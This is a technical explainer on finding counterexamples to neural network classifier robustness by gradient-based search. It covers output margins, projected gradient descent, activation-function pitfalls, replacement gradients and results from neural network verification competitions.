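# Gradient-based search for counterexamples to neural network robustness, using differentiable output margins

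## The robustness property, the output margin and the counterexample

A neural network classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its answer when someone alters an input very slightly. Local robustness requires every input in a given neighbourhood to receive the same label. Gradient-based counterexample search tests this requirement. It starts from an input in the neighbourhood and changes it step by step, each time in the direction that shrinks the required label's lead fastest, until the classifier assigns a different label or time runs out. Security researchers use the method to attack classifiers, and designers of verification tools use it to quickly refute false robustness claims.

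### Scores, labels and regions

The last layer of a classifier gives each label a score, also called a logit, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. N_j(x) denotes the score that the network N gives label j at the input x. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

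In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) write a robustness property as a pair (I, K). I is the input region, the set of inputs over which the property must hold. K is the target label, which the property requires throughout I, and all other labels are competing labels. The network satisfies the property if N_K(x) > N_j(x) for every x in I and every j ≠ K. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead use "target" for the wrong label that an attacker aims at, as do many later attack papers.

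The usual region is a box around a known input a, containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of a by at most ε. For an image, each pixel may change by at most ε. The choice of ε is a human judgement about the task. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ask for an ε small enough that the true label stays the same across the region. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, reasoning that the pixels are nearly all black or white and people still read the altered digits easily. With a much larger ε, the box around a 3 would contain genuine 8s, and a network that labelled them as 8s would violate the property despite being correct.

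### The margin

The property makes one comparison for each competing label. The margin collapses them into a single number:

F(x) = N_K(x) − max over j ≠ K of N_j(x)

The output margin F(x) is the target score minus the highest competing score. Equivalently, it is the smallest of the differences N_K(x) − N_j(x) over j ≠ K. An input x in I is a counterexample if F(x) ≤ 0.

The property holds exactly when the smallest value of F over I is positive. If the property holds, F is positive at every point of I, including the point where it is smallest. If the smallest value is positive, F is positive throughout I, so the target score is higher than every competing score there. Both directions assume that F has a smallest value on I, which is true when I is closed and bounded and the scores vary continuously with the input. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues,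 2017) relies on the same fact for a single network output.

Papers differ on whether a tie between the target label and a competitor violates the property. Under the strict inequality above, a tie gives F(x) = 0 and counts as a violation. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) follows the same rule. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) counts a violation only when a competitor is strictly ahead. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) writes the property with ≥, so that a tie satisfies it, but then sets up a search for outputs of zero or less, which would include the tie. The choice matters only when the minimum of F is exactly zero, in which case two correct programs can return opposite verdicts.

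A network from Anderson and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units and two labels, 0 and 1. The hidden units compute h₁ = max(x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(2x + 1, 0). The scores are N_0 = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and N_1 = −h₁ + h₂ + 2. With target label 1, the margin is N_1 − N_0, which simplifies to F(x) = 1 − 3·max(x − 1, 0).

| Input x | Score of label 0 | Score of label 1 | Margin F | Slope of F | Violation? |
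|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 | −3 | no |
| 4/3 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 | −3 | yes (tie) |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −3 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 | −3 | yes |

Anderson and colleagues report scores of 1 and 3 at x = 0, but their weights give 2 and 3. On the region from −1 to 1, the margin is 1 everywhere, so the property holds. On the region from −1 to 2, the smallest margin is −2, and every input from 4/3 to 2 is a counterexample.

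### Why misclassification gives no direction

Robey and colleagues point out that first-order methods, which use gradients, cannot search on the classification error, which is 0 where the network gives the target label and 1 where it does not. In the example, the error is 0 below 4/3 and 1 from there on, so its slope is zero everywhere except at 4/3, where it is undefined. The error is 0 at both x = −1 and x = 1.2, even though 1.2 is much closer to a violation. With many input coordinates, the gradient is likewise zero everywhere except on the boundary between labels, where it does not exist.

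The search can instead minimise or maximise a surrogate, which is a function with useful gradients that replaces the yes-or-no question. Many surrogates correspond only loosely to that question, but the margin corresponds exactly because its sign gives the answer. Robey and colleagues prove that searching for the margin's worst value over the region is equivalent to searching for a misclassification. The margin's size also measures how far the target label is ahead, which the error does not.

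That lead is measured in score, however, not in distance between inputs. In the example, the margin is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, but the first point is seven times as far from its nearest counterexample as the second is. Multiplying a network's scores by ten also multiplies every margin by ten, but it doesn't change which inputs are counterexamples. A large margin at one input is therefore weak evidence that there is no counterexample nearby.

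### A single descent step

The gradient of F at x, written ∇F(x), is a list with one number for each input coordinate. Each number is the rate at which F changes when that coordinate increases slightly and the rest stay fixed. Taken together they point in the direction in which F rises fastest, so a search for small margins moves the opposite way. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. A step of projected gradient descent (PGD) is then

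new x = Π(x − α∇F(x))

where α is the step size and Π moves a point that has left the input region back to the nearest point inside it. For a box, Π simply resets each coordinate that has gone too far to its limit.

In the example, take the region from −1 to 2, start at x = 1.2 and set α = 0.1. The gradient is −3, so the step leads to 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, where the margin is −0.5, so one step produces a counterexample. With α = 0.5, the step would end at 2.7, outside the region, and the projection would bring it back to 2, which is also a counterexample. But a search that starts at x = 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

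Random search would work as well as gradient-based search on an input with one coordinate, but not on one with hundreds. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why for a score that is linear in the input. If the input has n coordinates, the weights have average magnitude m, and every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by εmn. Random changes mostly cancel. With 784 pixels, all weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the coordinated change shifts the score by 7.84, while changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by about 0.28.

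In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network with two hidden layers misclassify all its MNIST training images, using optimised changes that averaged 0.065 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and raising the standard deviation to 0.3 gave an error rate of 4.3%.

### Refuting is easy and proving is not

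For any point x in the region I, F(x) is an upper bound on the smallest margin, so the property is false if F(x) is zero or lower. Anyone can confirm this by checking that x lies in I and running the network on it once, however x was found. Proving the property requires a guarantee that F stays above zero throughout I, including at the points nobody has tried. Evaluating more points cannot provide this guarantee without some knowledge of how quickly F can change between them. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", which describes the same limit in ordinary software.

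The asymmetry would disappear if the search always reached the global minimum. Anderson and colleagues note that such a minimiser would decide the property on its own. Gradient descent does not qualify, because it cannot establish that the low point it has reached is the lowest. A fast replacement is unlikely, because the exact problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0) as the hidden units above do. This means no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

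It is less clear how strongly a search that finds no counterexample supports robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final values of their surrogate clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do significantly better, but allowed that isolated worse points might still exist. This is reasonable evidence that PGD is a strong attack, but it does not rule out counterexamples that gradient methods miss.

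A search can miss many of the counterexamples that exist. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a defence called PixelDefend, which had kept 75% accuracy on small colour images in its original evaluation, and a stronger search reduced that accuracy to below 10%. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to contain 206 counterexamples at known places where standard gradient attacks do not find them. For those properties, it is wrong to conclude from a failed search that the network is robust, however many steps the search takes.

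*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the contest has had a standard format for counterexamples since 2022, but that requiring tools to supply proofs that no counterexample exists remains a longer-term goal.

### Early history

Earlier work on evading classifiers dealt with linear and similarly simple models. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended it to any classifier with a differentiable decision function, including support vector machines and neural networks. The classifiers had two labels, and the sign of a continuous function g determined which one they assigned. This function played the same role as the margin does with many labels. The attack followed the gradient of g downwards and moved the point back whenever it went beyond a maximum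 distance from the original. Its main application was malware hidden in PDF files. Biggio and colleagues warned that the descent could end in a flat region or a local minimum before reaching the boundary, and they added a term to the objective that steered the search towards inputs resembling known harmless files.

Szegedy and colleagues reported their results at the end of the same year and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They posed the slightly different problem of finding the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. Since they could not optimise over the label directly, they minimised the size of the change plus a continuous loss, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser. They found a barely visible change for every sample on every network they studied.

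The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then made the search faster. It takes a single step, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient of the training loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, this step is exactly the worst change in the box. For deeper networks it is an approximation, but it still made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST images at ε = 0.25. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated a smaller step many times, changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 and clipping the result to the box each time. They stressed that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image. Mądry and colleagues identified this procedure as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss, and ran it from many random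 starting points.

Most of these attacks used gradients of the training loss. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found that a difference of scores was the most effective. Their version targeted one chosen wrong label. By 2018, Uesato and colleagues were running PGD on the margin over a box, in the form given above.

Verification tools took up gradient search in the same years. Dutta and colleagues built Sherlock, which bounds a network's output by alternating between gradient steps and an exact solver. The gradient steps climb to a local maximum, and the solver either finds a higher point to resume from or certifies that there is none. Bunel and colleagues recast verification as finding the sign of a minimum, so the value at any point found by heuristic search is a valid upper bound on that minimum. In 2019 Anderson and colleagues had their verifier, Charon, run PGD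 on the margin before each attempt at a proof. Verifiers now often run such an attack first, as Zhou and colleagues describe, because finding a counterexample avoids the much larger computation of trying to prove a false property.

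## Which networks supply a usable gradient

In the one-input example above, a search from 1.2 found a counterexample in one step, while a search from 0 never moved. Both searches ran on the same network, so whether a gradient is useful depends on the input as well as the network. Continuity of the margin limits how much a small move can change it, and differentiability supplies a direction to move in.

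### Continuity and differentiability

In practice the relevant form of continuity is Lipschitz continuity, which means that, for some constant M, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than M·d. Anderson and colleagues note that the feed-forward and convolutional networks they analyse have this property. If every score has the constant M, the margin has a constant of at most 2M, because it is the difference of two quantities that each change at most that fast.

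The example network has the margin F(x) = 1 − 3·max(x − 1, 0), whose Lipschitz constant is 3. Any input with a margin of 1 is therefore at least 1/3 away from the nearest counterexample. The distance is exactly 1/3 at x = 1 and 4/3 at x = 0. The bound is the same on both sides of an input, so it can't be used to choose a search direction.

Differentiability adds the direction. If F has a gradient at x, then for a small move d

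F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·d

and the second term predicts the change. For the earlier step from 1.2 to 1.5 it predicts a fall of 0.9, which is exactly what happens. At x = 0.9 the gradient is 0 and the prediction is no change. A move of 0.5 nevertheless takes the margin from 1 to −0.2, because it crosses the point x = 1, where the slope changes.

With one input coordinate, the change in a Lipschitz function between two points equals the integral of its slope between them. If the margin is positive at the start of a search and negative at another point, its slope must therefore be non-zero somewhere between them. With many coordinates, the same is true along almost every straight line. So whenever a Lipschitz margin has a counterexample with F < 0, the slope is non-zero somewhere between the start and the counterexample, but it may be zero at the start itself. Continuity alone does not guarantee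 this. The Cantor function, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point.

### The chain rule from the margin to the input

A network is a chain of simple functions, and the chain rule multiplies their derivatives. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out the result for a ReLU network with L hidden layers:

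V = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ Σ⁽ᴸ⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁾ … Σ⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

Each W holds the weights of one layer. Each Σ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose input is positive and a 0 for the rest. Row j of V is the gradient of the score N_j, so the gradient of the pairwise difference between the target label K and a competing label j is row K minus row j. The margin has the same gradient wherever j is the single strongest competitor.

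Backpropagation multiplies from the output side, so it carries a single row of numbers through the network instead of a matrix. In the example the row starts as (−1, 1), because the margin is N_1 − N_0. Multiplying by the second layer's weights gives (−3, 0). The margin falls by 3 for each unit of h₁ and does not depend on h₂, because h₂ adds equally to both scores. At x = 1.5 both hidden units are active and the row stays (−3, 0). At x = 0 the input to h₁ is −1, so its entry in Σ is 0 and the row becomes (0, 0). Multiplying by the first layer's weights, 1 and 2, gives a slope of −3 at x = 1.5 and 0 at x = 0.

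The margin's gradient is zero at x = 0 because a unit is inactive and the scores' slopes cancel. Each score has a slope of 2 there, so a program that checks only whether the scores have gradients would miss the problem.

For other activations, each diagonal entry of Σ is the slope of the activation function at the corresponding unit's current input. Much of the difference between networks with usable gradients and those without comes from the size of these entries.

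### The case where one step is exact

If the scores are linear in the input, a pairwise difference has the form D(x) = w·x + b, where w is the target label's weights minus the competing label's. Each coordinate contributes its own term wᵢxᵢ and does not affect the others. Over a box of radius ε around a, the smallest value therefore puts every coordinate at whichever end of its range makes its own term smallest:

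xᵢ = aᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ), with D(x) = D(a) − ε·Σ|wᵢ|

When the margin is affine, a single step of size ε from a, against the sign of the gradient, reaches the margin's exact minimum over the box. If the pixel limits cut off part of the box, clipping the step to those limits still gives the exact minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues' result for logistic regression is the case with two labels.

A step along the plain gradient does worse than the sign step on a box, because it hardly moves the coordinates with small weights. With one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.1, the sign step lowers D by 10.9ε, while a plain gradient step whose largest movement is also ε lowers it by 1.99ε. The search then needs further steps to push the other 99 coordinates to their limits.

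For a linear classifier with many labels, taking one sign step for each competing label finds the smallest margin in the box. A single sign step on the margin itself may miss it, because the margin's gradient depends only on the highest-scoring competitor at the starting point.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Croce and Hein describe how its input space divides into finitely many polytopes, called linear regions, and how every score within a region is a linear function plus a constant. This also holds for convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and max or average pooling. If the whole box lies in one linear region, the sign step on a pairwise difference is exact for the network too. Usually the box crosses many regions, and the gradient describes only the current one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network, so checking them all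 is impractical.

Croce and Hein measured how much an attack can gain by working directly with a network's linear regions. Their method picks random points near an image, recovers the linear formula that applies at each, and solves for the closest misclassified input in that region. They tested it on 50 MNIST images and two small networks, for which an exact solver could find the smallest change that causes misclassification. Starting from the output of a fast gradient attack, their method found that smallest change every time. The changes found by Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack were on average 2.7% too large on one network and 6.9% on the other, and about 45% too large in the worst case on each. On networks this small, following gradients usually found a change close to the smallest, but a few were much too large.

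### Smooth activations that saturate

Sigmoid and tanh have a derivative everywhere. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both flatten out at the ends, which is called saturation. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, at z = 0, and falls to about 0.000045 at z = 10. The slope of tanh is 1 at z = 0 and about 0.000000008 at z = 10. The chain rule multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, so ten sigmoid layers contribute a factor of at most about one in a million, which the weights may or may not offset.

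A sign step uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so it moves just as far on a gradient of 10⁻⁹ as on a gradient of 1. It fails when the computed gradient is exactly zero, which rounding can cause. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, tanh(z) rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9. Software commonly computes the slope as 1 − tanh²(z), which is then 0. In double precision the limit is about 19. Switching from single to double precision may therefore be enough to restart a search that gets all-zero gradients on a tanh network.

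In single precision, the sigmoid's computed slope becomes zero above about z = 17, where the output rounds to 1. On the negative side, the slope is still nonzero at z = −80, because single precision can represent the small output there.

A ReLU network often has usable gradients even though it is not differentiable everywhere, while a smooth network can have gradients that are useless in practice. The loss function that an attack applies to the scores can also saturate, even where the scores have large gradients.

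### Kinks, ties and automatic differentiation

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Because ReLU is convex, any slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient there, meaning that a line with that slope through the kink never rises above the function. Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation, has to return one number, and the common libraries return 0.

A search often starts at an image, which can lie exactly on a boundary between linear regions. If the image has a black patch with pixel values of 0, and the first layer has no bias terms, every unit connected only to that patch has an input of exactly 0. The software then passes no gradient back through these units, although brightening the patch would activate many of them. Croce and Hein conclude that boundary points play no role in practice, because the boundaries have measure zero and a point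 drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never lies on one. That is a fair assumption for random points, so a small random change to the starting point avoids the problem.

In the example, the kink is at x = 1, with a slope of 0 on the left and −3 on the right. By the usual convention, the software returns a slope of 0 at the kink, so a search that starts exactly at 1 stays there, even though any move to the right lowers the margin.

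Automatic differentiation can also return a gradient that is wrong by any definition. The function max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the software returns 0 because it differentiates each term separately and, by convention, assigns each a slope of 0 there.

Ties between competing labels cause less trouble. The margin is the smallest of the pairwise differences, and at a tie two of them are equal. If the software picks one of the tied competitors and follows the gradient of its pairwise difference downwards, that difference falls, provided the gradient is not zero. The margin falls too, because it can never exceed that difference. Some operations instead split the gradient evenly between the tied labels, which also gives a direction in which the margin falls unless the two gradients cancel. For instance, if the differences are 1 + x and 1 − x,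 their average slope at x = 0 is zero, and the search stops where the margin is largest. In the PyTorch library, max along a dimension sends the gradient to a single entry, while amax splits it evenly among equal entries.

### Why "differentiable almost everywhere" is not enough

Anderson and colleagues require activation functions to be differentiable almost everywhere, which allows for the kinks of ReLU. That condition alone would also admit the step function (0 for negative inputs, 1 otherwise) and the sign function (−1 or 1), whose derivatives are 0 everywhere except at zero, where they are undefined. If every path from the input to the scores passes through such a unit, the margin's gradient is zero wherever it exists.

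Lipschitz continuity rules out functions with jumps, because a jump changes the output by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. The argument about integrals also fails for them. If the example used a step instead of a ReLU for h₁, its margin would be 1 below x = 1 and −2 from x = 1 onward. Counterexamples would fill a third of the region from −1 to 2, but no starting point would have a slope leading to them. In the original ReLU network, restarting the search to the right of x = 1 is enough to find one.

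Even in ReLU networks, the exact derivative can miss a useful direction. In *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) describe one such effect, "wrong blocking", in which raising a hidden unit's output would help the attack a great deal but the unit's input is just below zero. The derivative there is 0, so the backward pass discards this information, although a small increase in the input would switch the unit on. They also describe the opposite effect, "over transmission", in which a unit's input is barely above zero and lowering it would help the attack. The gradient implies that the gain will continue as the input falls, but it stops once the input reaches zero.

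ADV-ReLU, a method from Liu and colleagues, changes only the backward pass and leaves the network's outputs alone. At each ReLU layer, it ranks the units that wrongly block the gradient by a score that combines how close their input is to zero with the size of the incoming gradient, then sets the derivative to 1 for a small fraction at the top. It does the reverse for units that wrongly transmit the gradient, setting their derivative to 0. Liu and colleagues report that several attacks then needed smaller changes to succeed on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They advise against replacing every ReLU derivative with that of a smoother function, because this would disturb too many gradients that were already correct.

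Letting the gradient through h₁ in the example changes the slope at x = 0 from 0 to −3. With a step size of 0.1, the search then visits 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 before reaching a counterexample at 1.5. The altered slope is inaccurate for the first three steps, where the margin stays at 1, but it still moves the search toward the counterexample.

### Smoothing the example network

Another remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function that is never flat. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is the usual choice. It is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to z for large ones. The example's margin becomes

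F_s(x) = 1 − 3·ln(1 + e^(x − 1))

and its slope at x = 0 is −3/(1 + e) ≈ −0.81. A search from 0 with a step size of 0.1 now moves to the right and reaches a true counterexample, at about 1.42, on its twelfth step.

But the smoothed margin reaches zero near x = 0.07, where the true margin is still 1. The search's first step leads to 0.08, where a program that tested the smoothed margin would report a counterexample that does not exist. The search can take its direction from the smoothed network, but it has to test for counterexamples on the original one.

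The softplus function (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)) exceeds ReLU by at most (ln 2)/β, so increasing the sharpness parameter β brings the smoothed margin closer to the true one, but it also pushes the gradient for negative z back toward zero.

| Activation of h₁ | Slope of the margin at x = 0 | Margin reaches zero at | True margin there | Gradient steps from 0 to a true counterexample (step size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
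| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.81 | 0.07 | 1 | 12 |
| Softplus, β = 3 | −0.14 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 28 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | −0.00014 | 1.330 | 0.01 | about 7,350 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | never |

The last column is for plain gradient steps. Fourteen sign steps of 0.1 would reach a counterexample at any of the three sharpness values, because the slope always has the right sign. With β = 200, the slope at x = 0 has a magnitude of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds to zero, so the sign step fails too.

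One compromise is to start with a small β and raise it during the search, so that the early steps cross the flat region and the later ones follow something close to the true margin. The smoothed slope points towards a counterexample here because only one unit in the network matters, but this is not guaranteed on a large network.

### Replacement gradients for step-like networks

Designers use step-like activations to save memory and energy. A binarised network restricts its weights, activations or both to −1 and 1. A quantised network rounds its numbers to a fixed set of levels, often 256. In a spiking network, each unit adds up its inputs over time and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold.

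Sign, rounding and threshold operations on the activations obstruct a gradient-based counterexample search. Restricting the weights, for example to −1 and 1, does not, because the search changes only the input and a layer with these weights is as linear as any other.

Developers face the same obstacle when they train these networks, and attacks can use the same solution. The forward pass uses the true step, and the backward pass replaces the step's derivative with a substitute. The simplest version, the straight-through estimator, uses a derivative of 1, as if the step were the identity function. A common variant uses 1 when the unit's input is between −1 and 1, and 0 outside that range. Other versions use the derivative of a steep sigmoid or a similar bump centred on the threshold. Papers on spiking networks usually call these substitutes "surrogate gradients".

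A replacement gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the search still computes the true margin. The replacement can send the search in a poor direction, but it cannot create a false counterexample.

In the version of the example with a step for h₁, the clipped straight-through estimator gives a slope of −3 wherever x − 1 is between −1 and 1. A search from 0 with a step size of 0.1 moves through 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1.2, where the margin is −2. A search from −0.5 gets a gradient of zero and does not move, but it would also succeed without clipping.

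Replacing a step function's derivative with a nonzero substitute works better when the jumps are small. Rounding to 256 levels stays within half a level of a straight line, so a derivative of 1 describes its trend well. With only two levels, there is no such trend. In a spiking network, the gradient must also pass back through every time step. If the substitute derivative is a bump that is narrow compared with the neuron's usual distance from the threshold, the gradient becomes a product of many small numbers.

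A more basic weakness is that the replacement gradient depends on how the network is written down. Consider this margin on the region from −1 to 1:

F(x) = 1 − 2·step(−x − 0.2) − 0.5·step(x − 0.18)

Every input up to −0.2 is a counterexample, with a margin of −1. On the right, the margin falls only to 0.5. At x = 0 the clipped estimator gives a slope of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so a search with a step size of 0.1 moves left to −0.15 and then to −0.30, a counterexample. Multiplying the input of the second step by 5, so that it reads step(5x − 0.9), doesn't change the function, because a step depends only on the sign of its input. But the estimated slope at 0 becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the search moves right. When it reaches 0.40, clipping removes the second term and the search jumps back to 0.20. It then repeats the cycle from 0.20 to 0.40 and back forever.

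Binarised networks contain many arbitrary scale factors, for example in the normalisation layers that often come before a sign operation. An attacker can try several replacement derivatives and widths, and should not conclude much if one choice fails.

Away from kinks, the true gradient of a ReLU network depends only on the function the network computes, so it does not have this weakness. The Relusplitter benchmark, one of the contest tests in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gives some evidence that this helps in practice. It rewrites ReLU networks into equivalent ones in which more units can switch on or off within the input region, which makes proofs harder. On this benchmark, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then tries a proof, found all 24 counterexamples that the best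 tools found but proved only 28 of the 96 properties that those tools proved. The benchmark also contains some of the original networks, so these results do not isolate the effect of rewriting.

### Sign activations in the verification competitions

The same competition includes one benchmark with sign activations. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan built it from three binarised networks that recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

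| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign* (2023) uses three randomly chosen test images per network and five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255). Across the three networks, this gives 45 properties, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. The paper reports that the benchmark first appeared in the 2023 competition, where four of the seven tools produced results on it.

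Ladner and colleagues (2026) list results for three of the 13 tools in the contest. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties. Vibecheck, which the AI system Claude Code wrote for its developers over two months, found 22. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, found one, and no tool proved any of the properties.

At least 80% of these properties are therefore false, but most competing tools could not refute any of them. The competition report leaves out tools that timed out on every instance. SuperSimple and n2v both search with PGD, and their developers entered them for all benchmarks, but neither appears in the results for this one. Zero gradients would explain their absence, but so would an unsupported operation or networks too large for the time limit. The published results do not distinguish between these causes.

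It is also unclear how the winner, α,β-CROWN, found its 36 counterexamples. The competition report describes how it computes bounds and splits problems into smaller ones, but not how it searches for counterexamples through sign layers. The counterexamples show that a search on such networks can work, but they are little evidence of whether replacement gradients were the reason.

The same tool did better a year earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* credits it with 43 counterexamples in 45 instances, and lists no other tool and no proofs. Stricter checking in 2026 does not obviously explain the drop, because the 2025 count already made no allowance for rounding errors. The two editions may have used different images, since the benchmark draws them at random.

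SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, searches for counterexamples while treating the network as a black box. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, then refines the most promising areas with particle swarm optimisation, which compares output values at many points, and L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser. Its developer did not enter it for the traffic-sign benchmark, so the results cannot be used to compare it with the tools that found counterexamples there.

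## Choosing the function the search minimises

The worked examples so far have minimised the margin. Many published attacks instead maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and the choice can matter a great deal. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran searches of 100 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. On one network, robust accuracy, the percentage of test images still labelled correctly after the search, was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger search.

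A search that minimises a surrogate can miss counterexamples in two ways, which *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) treats as separate gaps. The surrogate's lowest point in the region may not be a counterexample, even though the region contains one, or it may be a counterexample that gradient steps never reach. Using the margin closes the first gap completely, because the margin's sign shows whether a point is a counterexample. It does not specifically address the second, so searches that use other functions can still find more counterexamples in practice.

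### The candidates

Let C be the number of labels, and let D_j be the pairwise difference between the target label K and a competing label j. The search minimises every function in this table. Attack papers usually maximise their surrogates, so some of the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

| Function | Formula | Gradient | Effect of multiplying all scores by a > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference D_j | N_K − N_j | ∇N_K − ∇N_j | Gradient grows by a, same direction |
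| Margin F | min over j ≠ K of D_j | ∇D_j for the strongest competitor | Gradient grows by a, same direction |
| Negative cross-entropy −CE | −log(1 + Σ exp(−D_j)) | Σ p_j ∇D_j | Direction and size both change |
| Log-sum-exp margin F_β | −(1/β)·log Σ exp(−βD_j) | Σ w_j ∇D_j | Like replacing β with aβ |
| Difference-of-logits ratio R | F / (s₁ − s₃) | Involves the top three scores | Gradient unchanged |

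The sums run over the competing labels. The p_j are softmax probabilities, the w_j are positive weights that add up to 1, and s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ are the three highest scores.

The margin's gradient depends only on the scores of the target label and its strongest competitor, so the other eight scores in a ten-label network don't affect the step. This works well if the strongest competitor can overtake the target label, but not if only a weaker one can.

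The gradient of cross-entropy points along an average of the pairwise gradients for all the competitors, with more weight on the likelier ones. Its size also carries a factor of 1 − p_K, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the target label. With ten labels and a score lead of 20 over each competitor, this factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In single precision, p_K then rounds to 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower the target score. The tiny parts that would raise the competing scores remain, so a sign step still moves the input, but in a distorted direction. Those parts also round to zero at a lead of roughly 90 to 100.

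The log-sum-exp margin replaces the hard choice of one competitor with a smooth average. It smooths only the comparison between labels and leaves the network's ReLU units alone. Its weights are

w_j = exp(−βD_j) / Σ exp(−βD_i)

so a large β puts almost all the weight on the strongest competitor, while a small β spreads it evenly. The sum of C − 1 positive terms is at least its largest term and at most C − 1 times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

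F − log(C − 1)/β ≤ F_β ≤ F

With ten labels, the error is at most 2.20 for β = 1 and 0.22 for β = 10. Since F_β can be negative where F is still positive, a negative F_β is not enough to report a counterexample. Robey and colleagues use the same smoothing in a variant of their training method. Log-sum-exp is never smaller than the maximum, so it gives an upper bound on the largest lead of any competitor, though they describe it as a lower bound. This mistake doesn't affect their attack, which handles each competing label separately.

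### What a cross-entropy value decides

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the target label's softmax probability. Dividing the numerator and denominator of that probability by exp(N_K) gives

CE = −log( exp(N_K) / Σ exp(N_j) ) = log(1 + Σ exp(N_j − N_K))

where the first sum runs over all labels and the last one only over the competing labels. A term in the last sum is below 1 if the target label is ahead of label j, exactly 1 at a tie and above 1 if j is ahead.

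If the cross-entropy is below log 2, the sum is below 1, and so is every term in it, so the network gives the target label. If the cross-entropy is above log C, the sum of the C − 1 terms exceeds C − 1, so at least one term exceeds 1 and the network misclassifies the input. Between log 2 and log C, the network may or may not give the target label. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives both limits, counting ties as errors, and shows that neither can be tightened.

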